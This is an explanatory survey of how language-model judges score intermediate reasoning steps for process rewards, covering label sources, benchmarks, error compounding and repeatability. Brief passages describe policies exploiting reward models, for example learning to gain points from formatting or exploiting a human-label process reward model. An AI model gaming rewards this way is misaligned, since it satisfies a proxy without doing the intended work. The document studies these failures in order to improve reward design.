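# How consistently language-model judges score intermediate steps used as training rewards

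## What does a language-model judge do when it scores steps?

Reward modelling turns a notion of good work into a number that can be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, attempts a task, and a reward function scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For arithmetic and code, the reward function can be a short program that compares the answer with a known one or runs a test. Essays, research plans and long sessions of tool use usually have no such checker, so developers use another model to score them.

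The older kind of scoring model is a reward model that learns from pairs of responses ranked by people. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The newer kind is a judge, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare another model's work. The policy learns to raise these scores, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe both kinds as proxies for the intended objective.

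A score affects the policy through how it compares with other scores. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, the policy makes several attempts at one task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding two points to every attempt in a group therefore leaves the advantages unchanged, but if a judge adds two points only to attempts with bullet lists, the policy learns to use bullet lists more often.

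Large developers already use language-model judges in training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes three examples. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy itself grades responses against a rubric. Kimi K2 relies on pairwise comparisons, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidates in a tournament. According to the paper, the developers don't report whether any of these judges' scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. All three judges assess whole responses, but a judge can also score the individual steps within a response.

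### Outcomes and processes

Suppose an office has $200 and wants 14 boxes of paper at $12 a box, plus $20 for delivery. Is the budget enough? A model writes:

1. The office needs 14 boxes at $12 each, and delivery costs $20.
2. The total cost is 14 × 12 + 20.
3. 14 × 12 = 158, so the total is $178.
4. The total is below $200, so the budget is enough.

Step 3 is wrong. The product is 168 and the total is $188. The final answer is still right, so an outcome reward, which scores only the finished answer, gives this solution full marks. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the outcome reward R_out(x, y) is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer y to problem x, and 0 otherwise. A process reward is the sum R_proc = Σ r_t(x, z_1…z_t), where r_t scores step t given the problem and the work so far, so step 3 can lose credit while the other steps keep theirs. An outcome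 reward model gives a finished answer one score, and a process reward model scores each step of a trajectory, the full sequence of steps a model produces for one task.

Process rewards are useful for credit assignment. When an agent makes forty tool calls and fails, a single reward of zero does not show which call was at fault. However, according to the textbook, process rewards are harder to collect, and a policy can exploit them more easily if the designer has specified them badly.

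Someone also has to decide what counts as a step. A step can be a line of reasoning, a tool call or a revision, and reasoning is commonly split at blank lines. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *STEPWISER* that this can separate a sentence from the equation that completes it. They instead trained a small model to divide its own reasoning into logical units, which lowered the average from 9.6 steps per solution to 6.0 at about the same accuracy. Splitting at blank lines works worse for models that reason at length before answering. For most open models of this kind, it produces more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens (word fragments) each, so each piece gives a judge little to assess.

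### Where step labels come from

A process reward model is trained on labelled steps. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists the three usual sources of these labels: human annotators, Monte Carlo estimation and a judge.

Human annotators provided the first step labels. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and process feedback on school arithmetic problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on single steps, and found that a model trained on such verdicts was better at picking good solutions out of a batch than one trained on outcomes. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, so later researchers looked for automatic ones.

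Monte Carlo estimation uses sampling instead of an annotator to score steps. The policy generates several continuations from the step to the end of the problem, and the step's score is the share that reach the known right answer. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per step, and labelling with a 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors. Under the simplest rule, a step is labelled good if at least one continuation succeeds. As they point out, this rule gives the same label to a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, so they also tried labels based on the change in success rate.

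This procedure measures how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer after the step, which can differ from whether the step itself is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. A wrong step can score high because the policy later corrects itself, or a correct step can score low because the policy later makes a mistake. The paper order example shows a third way, since the false total of $178 is still below $200 and nearly every continuation from it will answer correctly. The study's labels, which mark a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds, matched the human verdicts in PRM800K's test set for between 61.0% and 66.5% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations.

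A judge evaluates the step directly, without continuations and often without a known answer, so it is the easiest method to use in domains that have no answer key. Different sources of step scores can also be combined. Xie and colleagues keep the Monte Carlo procedure but use a judge to discard continuations that succeeded by correcting the step in question.

### What the prompt contains

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt from September 2026, with the typical parts, to have GPT-5.6 label candidate steps in mathematical reasoning. The prompt gives the judge the problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate step. The judge rates the step's validity (valid, minor issue or invalid) and local progress (substantial, moderate, minimal or harmful), then combines the two ratings into a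 label. A step is positive if it is at least essentially valid and makes substantial progress. It is negative if it is invalid, harmful or clearly repetitive, irrelevant or unproductive, and neutral otherwise. The judge returns a short structured record with both ratings, the label, a confidence value and a justification of two to four sentences.

Two doctoral-level annotators reviewed 200 of these labels and both accepted 86.5% of them, though they could see each label and its justification, which is an easier test than labelling blind. The labels were used to find directions in the model's internal activations associated with progress, not to train a reward model, but the prompt would suit either purpose.

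The judge in *STEPWISER* receives the same three inputs but checks whether the new chunk contains any explicit error. The two prompts give the same result on step 3 of the paper order but can give different results on step 1, which only restates the question. Step 1 passes the *STEPWISER* prompt because it has no error, but under the first prompt its lack of progress makes it neutral or even negative. This difference comes from the criteria and doesn't make either judge inconsistent, so a comparison of their scores has to allow for it.

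Prompts also differ in how much context they include. *RelPRM* (2026), a process reward model for questions about images, receives the image, the question, the preceding steps and the current step, but no later steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), which scores agents that operate a computer, explores the trajectory before scoring. Its offline evaluation counts a detour as correct if the agent later recovers, which a judge can determine only by seeing the later steps. The scope of comparison covers which items the judge assesses together, how much surrounding text it receives and which criteria apply. The judge may assess items one at a time (a pointwise score), two together (a pairwise comparison) or several in one call (a groupwise ranking).

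### Three uses of the scores

In the first use, a judge labels data and a process reward model trains on the labels. In the vision-language work above, GPT-4o rated steps good, neutral or bad, and its labels went into the training data for a process reward model that then supplied the rewards. The judge is no longer used when the policy trains, but its mistakes remain in the dataset, where people can look for them.

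In the second use, the judge scores each step while the policy is learning. For medical reasoning, *FaithMed* (2026) has a judge mark each step pass or fail on the rubric items that apply to it, and rewards a step for beating alternatives from similar situations. *SeekJudge* sorts each step into one of nine classes and uses that class's score in the reward. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets step scores from a general-purpose model not trained for the task and adds them to the advantage computed from the outcome.

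In the third use, a judge scores successive states of the work, and the reward is the gain from one state to the next. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, do this within a single solution. Their judge compares longer and longer prefixes of the policy's attempt with a reference solution that the policy never receives, and gives each prefix a score from 1 to 5, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The training signal for each segment after the first is s_t − s_(t−1), the new prefix's score minus the previous one's, so a segment that leaves the score unchanged gets zero reward even if the earlier work was good. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues tolerate some error in the scores because this stage only prepares the policy for later training on checked answers.

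The same idea applies to whole redrafts. Suppose the model revises the paper order. It corrects step 3 to "14 × 12 = 168, so the total is $188", turns step 1 into a bulleted list, and leaves steps 2 and 4 unchanged. A judge that scores the soundness of the reasoning from 0 to 10 gives the first draft 6 and the revision 9, a gain of 3.

Published systems reward successive drafts differently. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to write research proposals, has a judge score every draft and adds up the rewards. If the rewards were the plain scores, the paper order would total 15, and two drafts scoring 8 each would beat it with 16, even though the second draft improved nothing. Rewarding the gain reverses the ranking, but it also favors a poor first draft, because a low first score leaves more room to improve. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm, rewards the first draft on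 its own and gives the revision a separate reward for improvement, using the correct label as part of the calculation.

*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the correctness of the final answer before and after revision instead of using a judge's score. It rewards a successful correction and penalises an unnecessary one. It would penalise the revised paper order, because "the budget is enough" was right in both drafts. A step-level judge is attractive here because it can credit a repair that does not show in the final answer.

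A higher score may not mean higher quality. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a judge scored whole patent drafts over rounds of revision, with no training involved. The average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the writing model received the judge's feedback, and to 6.33 when it revised without it. The paper warns against assuming that a professional would see equal gains.

### Repeatable, accurate and responsive

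Repeatability is how closely a judge's scores agree when it scores the same input again under the same conditions. Accuracy is how often its verdict is right, which for steps usually means agreement with a careful human label. If a judge scores the incorrect step 3 of the first draft for correctness ten times and returns 10 out of 10 every time, it is perfectly repeatable but wrong each time. Averaging the scores would not help, because the mean would still be 10. A judge whose scores varied between 1 and 3 would be less repeatable but far more useful.

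Drift is a change in the standard a judge applies, so that work of the same quality gets a different score. If a judge scores the first draft 6 every time in March and 8 every time in June, it was repeatable in both months, but its standard changed in between. A developer can detect this by rescoring an anchor set, a fixed collection of items, at intervals. *PromptOps* (2026) defines "judge drift" differently, as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy as the stream of cases changes. This can happen even when every old case keeps its old score.

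The remaining two terms concern edits. An unrelated edit should leave the verdict on the criterion alone, and a relevant edit should change it. Invariance is the share of unrelated edits after which the verdict stays the same; sensitivity is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write the pair as

S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] for unrelated edits T, and R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for relevant edits T,

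where J(x) is the verdict on item x and Tx is the item after the edit. They prove that neither number limits the other. A judge that returns the same verdict on everything scores (1, 0), like a thermometer stuck at one reading, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit at all scores (0, 1). A test of invariance alone would give the stuck judge top marks.

Their items are single scientific claims, but the definitions apply unchanged to steps. *RelPRM* already uses a similar distinction to train a step scorer, whose score should change only when an edit changes whether the step is true. When a judge returns a number, the definitions need a rule for which scores count as the same verdict; Chen and colleagues ask for a graded score and apply their own cut-off. A verdict can also change between two identical calls, so a change after an edit is weak evidence by itself that the edit caused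 it. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how judges respond to reworded requests, compares each judge's consistency under rewording with its consistency when the same request is repeated.

### What should the revision earn?

If the criterion is sound reasoning, the revised paper order contains one relevant edit, the correction in step 3, and one unrelated edit, the new bulleted layout of step 1. The correction changes only two digits, while the new layout changes the whole step. Chen and colleagues stress that an edit's class depends on the criterion, not on the edit's size. If the judge were scoring presentation, the layout would be the relevant edit and the correction the unrelated one.

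The 3-point gain alone doesn't show which edit raised the score. Scoring two more drafts, one with only the bullets and one with only the correction, would separate their effects. A judge that scores sound reasoning should give the bullets-only draft a 6, like the original, and the correction-only draft a 9, like the full revision. If the bullets-only draft scores 8 instead, two of the three points came from formatting, and a policy in training can gain those two points without learning any multiplication.

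So the reward should depend only on the repair to step 3, not on other differences between the two judge calls, such as layout, random variation or a change of judge. It is less clear how many points the repair deserves. A large reward makes sense if the judge scores validity, because the repair made a false statement true. A judge that scores progress towards the answer might give it almost nothing, because $178 and $188 are both below $200.

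## How often does a judge label a step correctly?

A judge can reward the repair to step 3 only if it detects that 14 × 12 isn't 158. How often judges detect such errors depends a lot on the judge and on the problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had graduates check the labels that three judges gave to steps in long mathematical solutions. The graduates accepted 66.8% of GPT-4o's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96.3% of those from o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. These figures could be too high or too low, because the graduates could see each judge's rationale, which may have made them more likely to agree, but they also rejected correct labels if the rationale was unreasonable.

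### Locating the first error

Benchmarks avoid this problem by collecting human labels in advance. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, has 3,400 solutions to problems from four sets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). The judge must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and c its accuracy on fully correct ones, its score is the harmonic mean

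F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

GPT-4o located the first error in 45.2% of the incorrect Omni-MATH solutions and cleared 65.6% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 53.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two rates, so a judge that passes every step scores 0 because it locates no errors.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o scored an average of 61.9 across the four sets and o1-mini 87.9. Even o1-mini did worse on harder problems, locating 88.9% of the first errors in GSM8K and 74.8% in Omni-MATH.

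### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also compared the three sources of step labels by training a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each. The Monte Carlo method labeled a step correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. The judge labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked every step of the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K. A fourth model was trained on Math-Shepherd, an older Monte Carlo dataset.

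| Source of labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions. The model trained on judge labels scored 6.4 points higher than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the whole advantage comes from harder problems. The judge-label model scored lower on GSM8K, 60.9 against 74.0, but higher on Omni-MATH, 36.1 against 19.8. The model trained on human labels scored highest with the least data, though PRM800K covers different problems and solutions, which may explain some of its lead.

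The model trained on judge labels was lenient. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95.4% of the correct solutions but located only 22.3% of the errors. As a source of rewards, it would give many wrong steps full credit. It also did much worse than the judge that labeled its training data, which scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. The table therefore measures the labels only through what a small model learned from them.

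The last column shows how often the final answer was right when the reward model picked one of eight solutions. The new Monte Carlo labels rank first on this measure, and the human labels rank below the judge's. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this reversal to solutions like the paper order, which reach a right answer through a wrong step. A reward model that gives such a solution a low score does worse on a test that checks only final answers. ProcessBench has 521 of these solutions, or 15.3% of the total. None of the four models beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

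The study then combined two of the sources by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo procedure agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, so at least one of the two methods must have been wrong on each of the others. On ProcessBench, a model trained on the surviving solutions clearly beat the Monte Carlo model and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge labels, with less data. When the study started with 3 million solutions, which the filter cut to 1.5 million, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 and a 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3, both well above the score of the judge that had helped to label their data.

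Small improvements in label accuracy can greatly improve a process reward model. Xie and colleagues' judge filter raised the accuracy of Monte Carlo labels from 66.5% to 69.3% for one continuation model. The ProcessBench score of the reward model trained on such labels rose from 30.4 to 44.3.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

Recent process reward models have not overtaken the best judge of 2024. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a ProcessBench score of 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model that sees later steps as well as earlier ones, compared with 87.9 for o1-mini, the highest score in the paper's table. Every judge in the table dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover current frontier models, which may well do better.

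*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with more kinds of error. GPT-4o inserted the errors, which include contradictions, missing conditions and redundant steps, into correct solutions from PRM800K. The test has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Its score is the average of two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. People scored 83.8 and the best model scored 68.8.

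The larger GPRM model has since reached 74.6, but its training included examples from PRM800K, the source of the benchmark's solutions, so the gap between GPRM and people is probably wider than nine points. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because of this overlap.

Outside mathematics, false alarms can be as big a problem as missed errors. *MedPRMBench* (2026) applies the same score to medical reasoning. One published medical reward model caught 83.8% of the wrong steps in that benchmark but scored only 56.1, because it also marked many correct steps as wrong.

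### What counts as a correct step?

All these figures rest on the assumption that each step has one right label, which is often false. Suppose the paper order had a fifth step: "Check: 14 × 12 = 168, so the total is $188, which is still below $200." Step 3 is plainly wrong, but three of the others are debatable. Step 1 is true but only repeats the question. Step 4 draws a valid inference from the false total of $178, and its conclusion happens to be true. Step 5 is right, but it corrects an earlier mistake.

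One solution is to stop labeling at the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines its labels by the position of that error, because what counts as correct may become ambiguous afterwards. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues delete all later steps from their training data. Steps 4 and 5 then get no label.

Another approach, used by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, is to label the whole solution up to a given step. An early error remains part of every longer stretch, so once the label becomes incorrect, it stays incorrect. Taken literally, this marks step 5 as wrong, though Jia and colleagues treat solutions with self-correction separately. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also counts every step after the first error as incorrect when evaluating its models, but acknowledges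 that this may not match how reasoning actually proceeds.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat steps that are true but useless. PRMBench counts a redundant step as a fault, while VisualProcessBench, a benchmark for reasoning about images, has a neutral label that its metric ignores, according to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026). So a judge that accepts step 1 could lose points on PRMBench but not on VisualProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter model from the label comparison scored 73.9 on PRMBench's soundness categories but only 50.4 on redundancy, where people scored 80.2. Its training labels were about whether steps were correct, so its low redundancy score isn't surprising.

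### Error propagation and error cessation

When a model reasons at length, ignoring everything after the first error discards much useful work. Yang, He and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The best accepted 98% of the solutions that had no errors, but only 88% of those that contained a mistake and then corrected it. The weakest accepted 79% of the error-free solutions and 27% of the corrected ones.

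They added two rules to the judge's prompt to fix this. Under the error propagation rule, a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under the error cessation rule, a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach free of errors. Under these rules, step 4 of the paper order is incorrect and step 5 is correct, although both come after the error. The rules don't change the label for step 1 because they don't address usefulness.

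The judge, o1, labelled about 1.7 million steps, which were used to train a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. When this model picked from 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it chose a correct one 81.6% of the time, against 77.8% for the next best model. On single steps it reached an F1 of 0.828, against 0.768. However, o1 also helped to label the single-step test, which follows the new rules, while the rival models had learned other conventions. Some of the lead on that test may therefore come from the model having learned the same definitions that the test uses.

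A separate experiment tested whether labelling steps after the first error helps. Accuracy on MATH500 with 64 candidates was 78.0% when the solutions were cut off at the first error and 79.2% when the same solutions kept their later labels. It was also 79.2% when more cut-off solutions were added to match the number of labels. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, accuracy was 23.3% with the full labels and 16.7% without them, a difference of two problems. The rules get more training data from each solution, but the evidence that they give better labels is weak.

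### Step scoring in 14 domains

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether step scoring helps with multi-step solutions to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 domains, including law and health. They compared outcome and process reward models, each in two versions. The discriminative version outputs a score directly, and the generative version writes out a check of the solution before giving a verdict. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps, and the outcome labels came from the answer key.

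The models then chose the best of several solutions to each question. The generative outcome model did best overall, with no notable weakness in any domain. The two discriminative models did about equally well, and the generative process model did clearly worse. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to noise in the automatic step labels and the difficulty of scoring long solutions.

The first explanation, label noise, was tested by randomly flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. The discriminative process model got much worse, but the generative one still performed well. So label noise alone can't explain why the generative process model came last. The flips were artificial and confined to mathematics, so they don't show how noisy the labels were in law or health.

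The argument that length matters is partly mathematical. A process reward model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution, especially if the lowest step score is used as the score for the whole solution. Under the paper's assumptions, the process model's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a fixed bound. But that bound assumes an outcome model's random error doesn't grow with length, which is close to assuming the result.

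Both process models became less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the number of steps rose. But across domains, the correlation between average length and improvement over majority voting was −0.608 for the generative model and only −0.058 for the discriminative one.

Agreement filtering contributed to the generative process model's weaker results. The model was trained only on written checks whose verdict on each step matched the existing label. Long solutions have more steps on which the verdict and label can disagree, so the filter removed them disproportionately, but the test included many of them. Domains where the training and test lengths differed more tended to show smaller gains (a correlation of −0.625). The filter worked well for Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, but it can remove the cases a step scorer most needs to learn from.

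Lee and colleagues also found that process models did badly on ProcessBench solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, which they call "aha" moments because the reasoning recovers. But the original paper-order solution also has a wrong step and a right answer, and it never corrects its false total. A process model is correct to reject it, even if a test of final answers counts this as a failure.

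### Where step scoring helped

If noisy labels are to blame, step scoring should do better with clean ones. In Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the discriminative process model, trained on human labels, beat the discriminative outcome model overall. The generative process model still did slightly worse than the generative outcome model, so cleaner labels didn't remove the whole disadvantage.

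A process model trained on automatic labels can still slightly outperform an outcome model. The 72-billion-parameter process model that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained on filtered labels averaged 69.3% when choosing among eight solutions, against 68.9% for an outcome model of the same size. However, the process model scored lower on four of the seven test sets.

Gadetsky and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Without human labels or answer keys, they had a language model look at several solutions together and estimate how plausible each position was for the first error, then trained a process reward model on those estimates. The reward model located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging each solution separately. As a training reward, it raised one small policy's accuracy by 4% over a reward for correct final answers. It also held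 up better in training than a process reward model trained on human labels, which the policy quickly learned to exploit, so more accurate labels don't guarantee a better reward.

The process model from Yang, He and colleagues beat other process models by 0.4 percentage points on GSM8K, where solutions averaged 6.9 steps, and by 8.0 points on AIME 2024, where they averaged 25.8. Their labels give credit when a solution recovers from an earlier mistake, and they rank solutions by the score of the final step, so one false alarm in the middle doesn't rule a solution out. They didn't compare their model with an outcome model, so this doesn't overturn the 14-domain result, but it suggests that much of the penalty for length comes from how the labels treat recovery and how the step scores are combined.

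### How label errors compound

Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of steps and each error is independent of the rest. The chance that it labels all 20 steps of a trajectory correctly is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

So about 64% of trajectories contain at least one wrong label. At the 96.3% accuracy o1 reached in the check by graduates, 47% of 20-step trajectories would have no wrong labels, compared with about 3 in 10,000 at GPT-4o's 66.8%. To label nine in ten such trajectories perfectly, a judge could mislabel only about one step in 200.

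The effect of labeling errors depends on how the scores are used. If a solution is rejected whenever any step is marked wrong, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps will reject 64% of fully correct 20-step solutions. If each step earns its own reward, the same judge gives a misleading reward on one of those 20 steps on average, and the other 19 rewards are still informative.

Some problems are harder to judge than others, so real errors aren't independent. Suppose the judge mislabels 1% of steps on half of the problems and 9% on the other half. The average is still 5%, but the share of perfectly labelled 20-step trajectories rises from 36% to 48%, and most of the failures are on the hard half. An error on one step also makes an error on the next more likely. A judge that misses the false product in step 3 of the paper order will probably accept step 4 too, since step 4 is wrong only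 because it relies on step 3.

How much agreement filtering can achieve also depends on whether the labellers make the same mistakes. If two labellers each get 10% of steps wrong independently, they agree on 82% of steps, and 98.8% of the agreed labels are right. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every step, and only 90% of the labels are right. A judge and a Monte Carlo procedure are somewhat less likely to make the same mistakes, because the judge reads the step and the procedure samples what follows it. But they can still both mislabel a step. Continuations don't expose the false $178, so if the judge also misses the multiplication error, the wrong label passes the filter.

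## Does a judge give the same step the same score twice?

A judge can pass a step in one call and fail it in the next, even when the prompt is identical. Accuracy figures like o1's 96.3% don't measure this variation. If the training system calls the judge only once per step, some of the policy's reward depends on chance.

### Three measures of repeatability

Exact agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict in two runs. Suppose a judge marks 100 steps pass or fail, twice. It passes 85 steps both times, fails 5 both times and gives the other 10 different verdicts, so the two runs agree on 90%. Much of this agreement could be chance, since each run passes about 90 steps, and two runs that passed that many at random would agree on about 82%.

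Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

In the example, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so alpha is about 0.44. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. For graded scores, the formula can weight each disagreement by its size, so that a 7 against an 8 counts less than a 2 against a 9.

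The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_repeat),

where σ²_repeat is the variance between repeated scores of the same item. If the variance between steps is 4 and the variance between repeated scores is 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the same judge scores steps that are more alike, with a variance of only 1 between them, the ICC falls to 0.5 although the judge is exactly as noisy as before.

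### Why the published figures differ

Published estimates of repeatability range from poor to nearly perfect. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same material three times. On MT-Bench, where the judge reads two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

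Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, tested a judge they used to train a policy on mathematics. The judge checks a solution against a short list of criteria and links each criterion to a step. When the judge scored 10 solutions 10 times each, its verdicts on the criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983 and its links to steps at 0.997.

The largest of these studies, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), ran 17 judges three to five times on MT-Bench, the same benchmark *Rating Roulette* used. Its results were very different, with no judge's alpha falling below 0.888.

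| Study | Verdict | Runs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Better of two conversations, or a tie | 3, temperature 0.6 | Alpha | 0.265–0.563 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Does a summary contradict its source? | 3, temperature 0.6 | Alpha | 0.326–0.788 |
| Norman and colleagues | Better of two conversations, or a tie | 3–5, temperature 0 | Alpha | 0.888–0.992 |
| Xie, Zhao and colleagues | Does a solution meet a criterion? | 10 | Exact agreement | 0.983 |

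Temperature probably explains most of the gap between the two MT-Bench results. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it often picks others. Llama 3.1 70B had an alpha of 0.265 at temperature 0.6, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, had 0.954 at temperature 0. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and Haldar and Hockenmaier used fewer conversations. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so their figures may not apply to judges that reason at length.

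Repeatability also depends on the model and the criterion. In *Rating Roulette*, Qwen 3's scores were much more repeatable than Llama 3.1's on both tasks at the same temperature. When the three models rated summaries from 1 to 5, all of them were unreliable on fluency, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy.

The step-level result uses exact agreement, which gives higher values than a chance-corrected measure like alpha, but this explains little of the difference. The judge and the human annotators in that study agreed on 89.3% of criteria, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.76. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. If the rescored solutions had a similar mix of verdicts, the exact agreement of 0.983 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.96.

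A more likely reason is that the questions are narrow. One criterion is whether the solution correctly expands a product to xy + 2 + 1/xy, which leaves the judge much less to weigh than the overall merit of two conversations. The judge can also easily link a criterion to the same step each time when there are few steps to choose from, and solutions to problems from the same training set averaged about five steps. This is encouraging for step scoring, though the test covered only one judge and ten solutions. Answers could be much less stable for a vague question, such as whether a step makes substantial progress.

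High repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy. The same judge agreed with itself 99.7% of the time on which step a criterion belonged to, but with people only 80.7% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, with an alpha of 0.992 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, a set of harder pairs with objectively correct answers, it was almost as repeatable but had the third-lowest chance-corrected accuracy of 21 judges. Much of its consistency came from favoring the answer in a particular position.

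### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same score

Every judge in the 17-judge study changed some of its verdicts between runs at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable token and the same prompt should give the same output. The study turned caching off so that each run was a fresh computation.

One cause of differing scores is rounding. A language model computes its probabilities by adding up long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server can split up the sums differently depending on how many other requests it is processing, which the person sending the prompt can't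 see or control.

These differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But if scores of 7 and 8 are almost equally probable, they can determine which one the judge writes. If the judge writes an explanation before scoring, there are more words where this can happen, and one different word early on changes the text that all the later words depend on. A hosted judge's scores can also change between calls if the provider updates the model or its serving software.

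Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off also makes a judge less accurate, but their evidence is weak. On the summary task, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average for a single run with sampling, which is no more than the ordinary variation between runs.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

How much of the variation comes from temperature depends on the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this in an audit of essay scoring, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese essays written for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and all but one of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay three times at temperature 0.7. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed all of the variance between repeated calls for one judge,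 but only 38% for the judge it helped least.

The judges were still fairly repeatable at temperature 0.7. Nine of them reached a reliability of 0.80, calculated in the same way as the ICC above, with a single call. The other three needed the average of two calls' scores.

The larger problem was severity, a judge's general tendency to score high or low. On ENEM essays, which are scored out of 1,000 points, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. The reference scores come from online essay-marking platforms and may be too high or low overall, but this doesn't affect the gap between judges. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the averages of two trained human raters differed by about 1%. All twelve judges had similar correlations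 with the human ENEM scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift in scores doesn't change the correlation.

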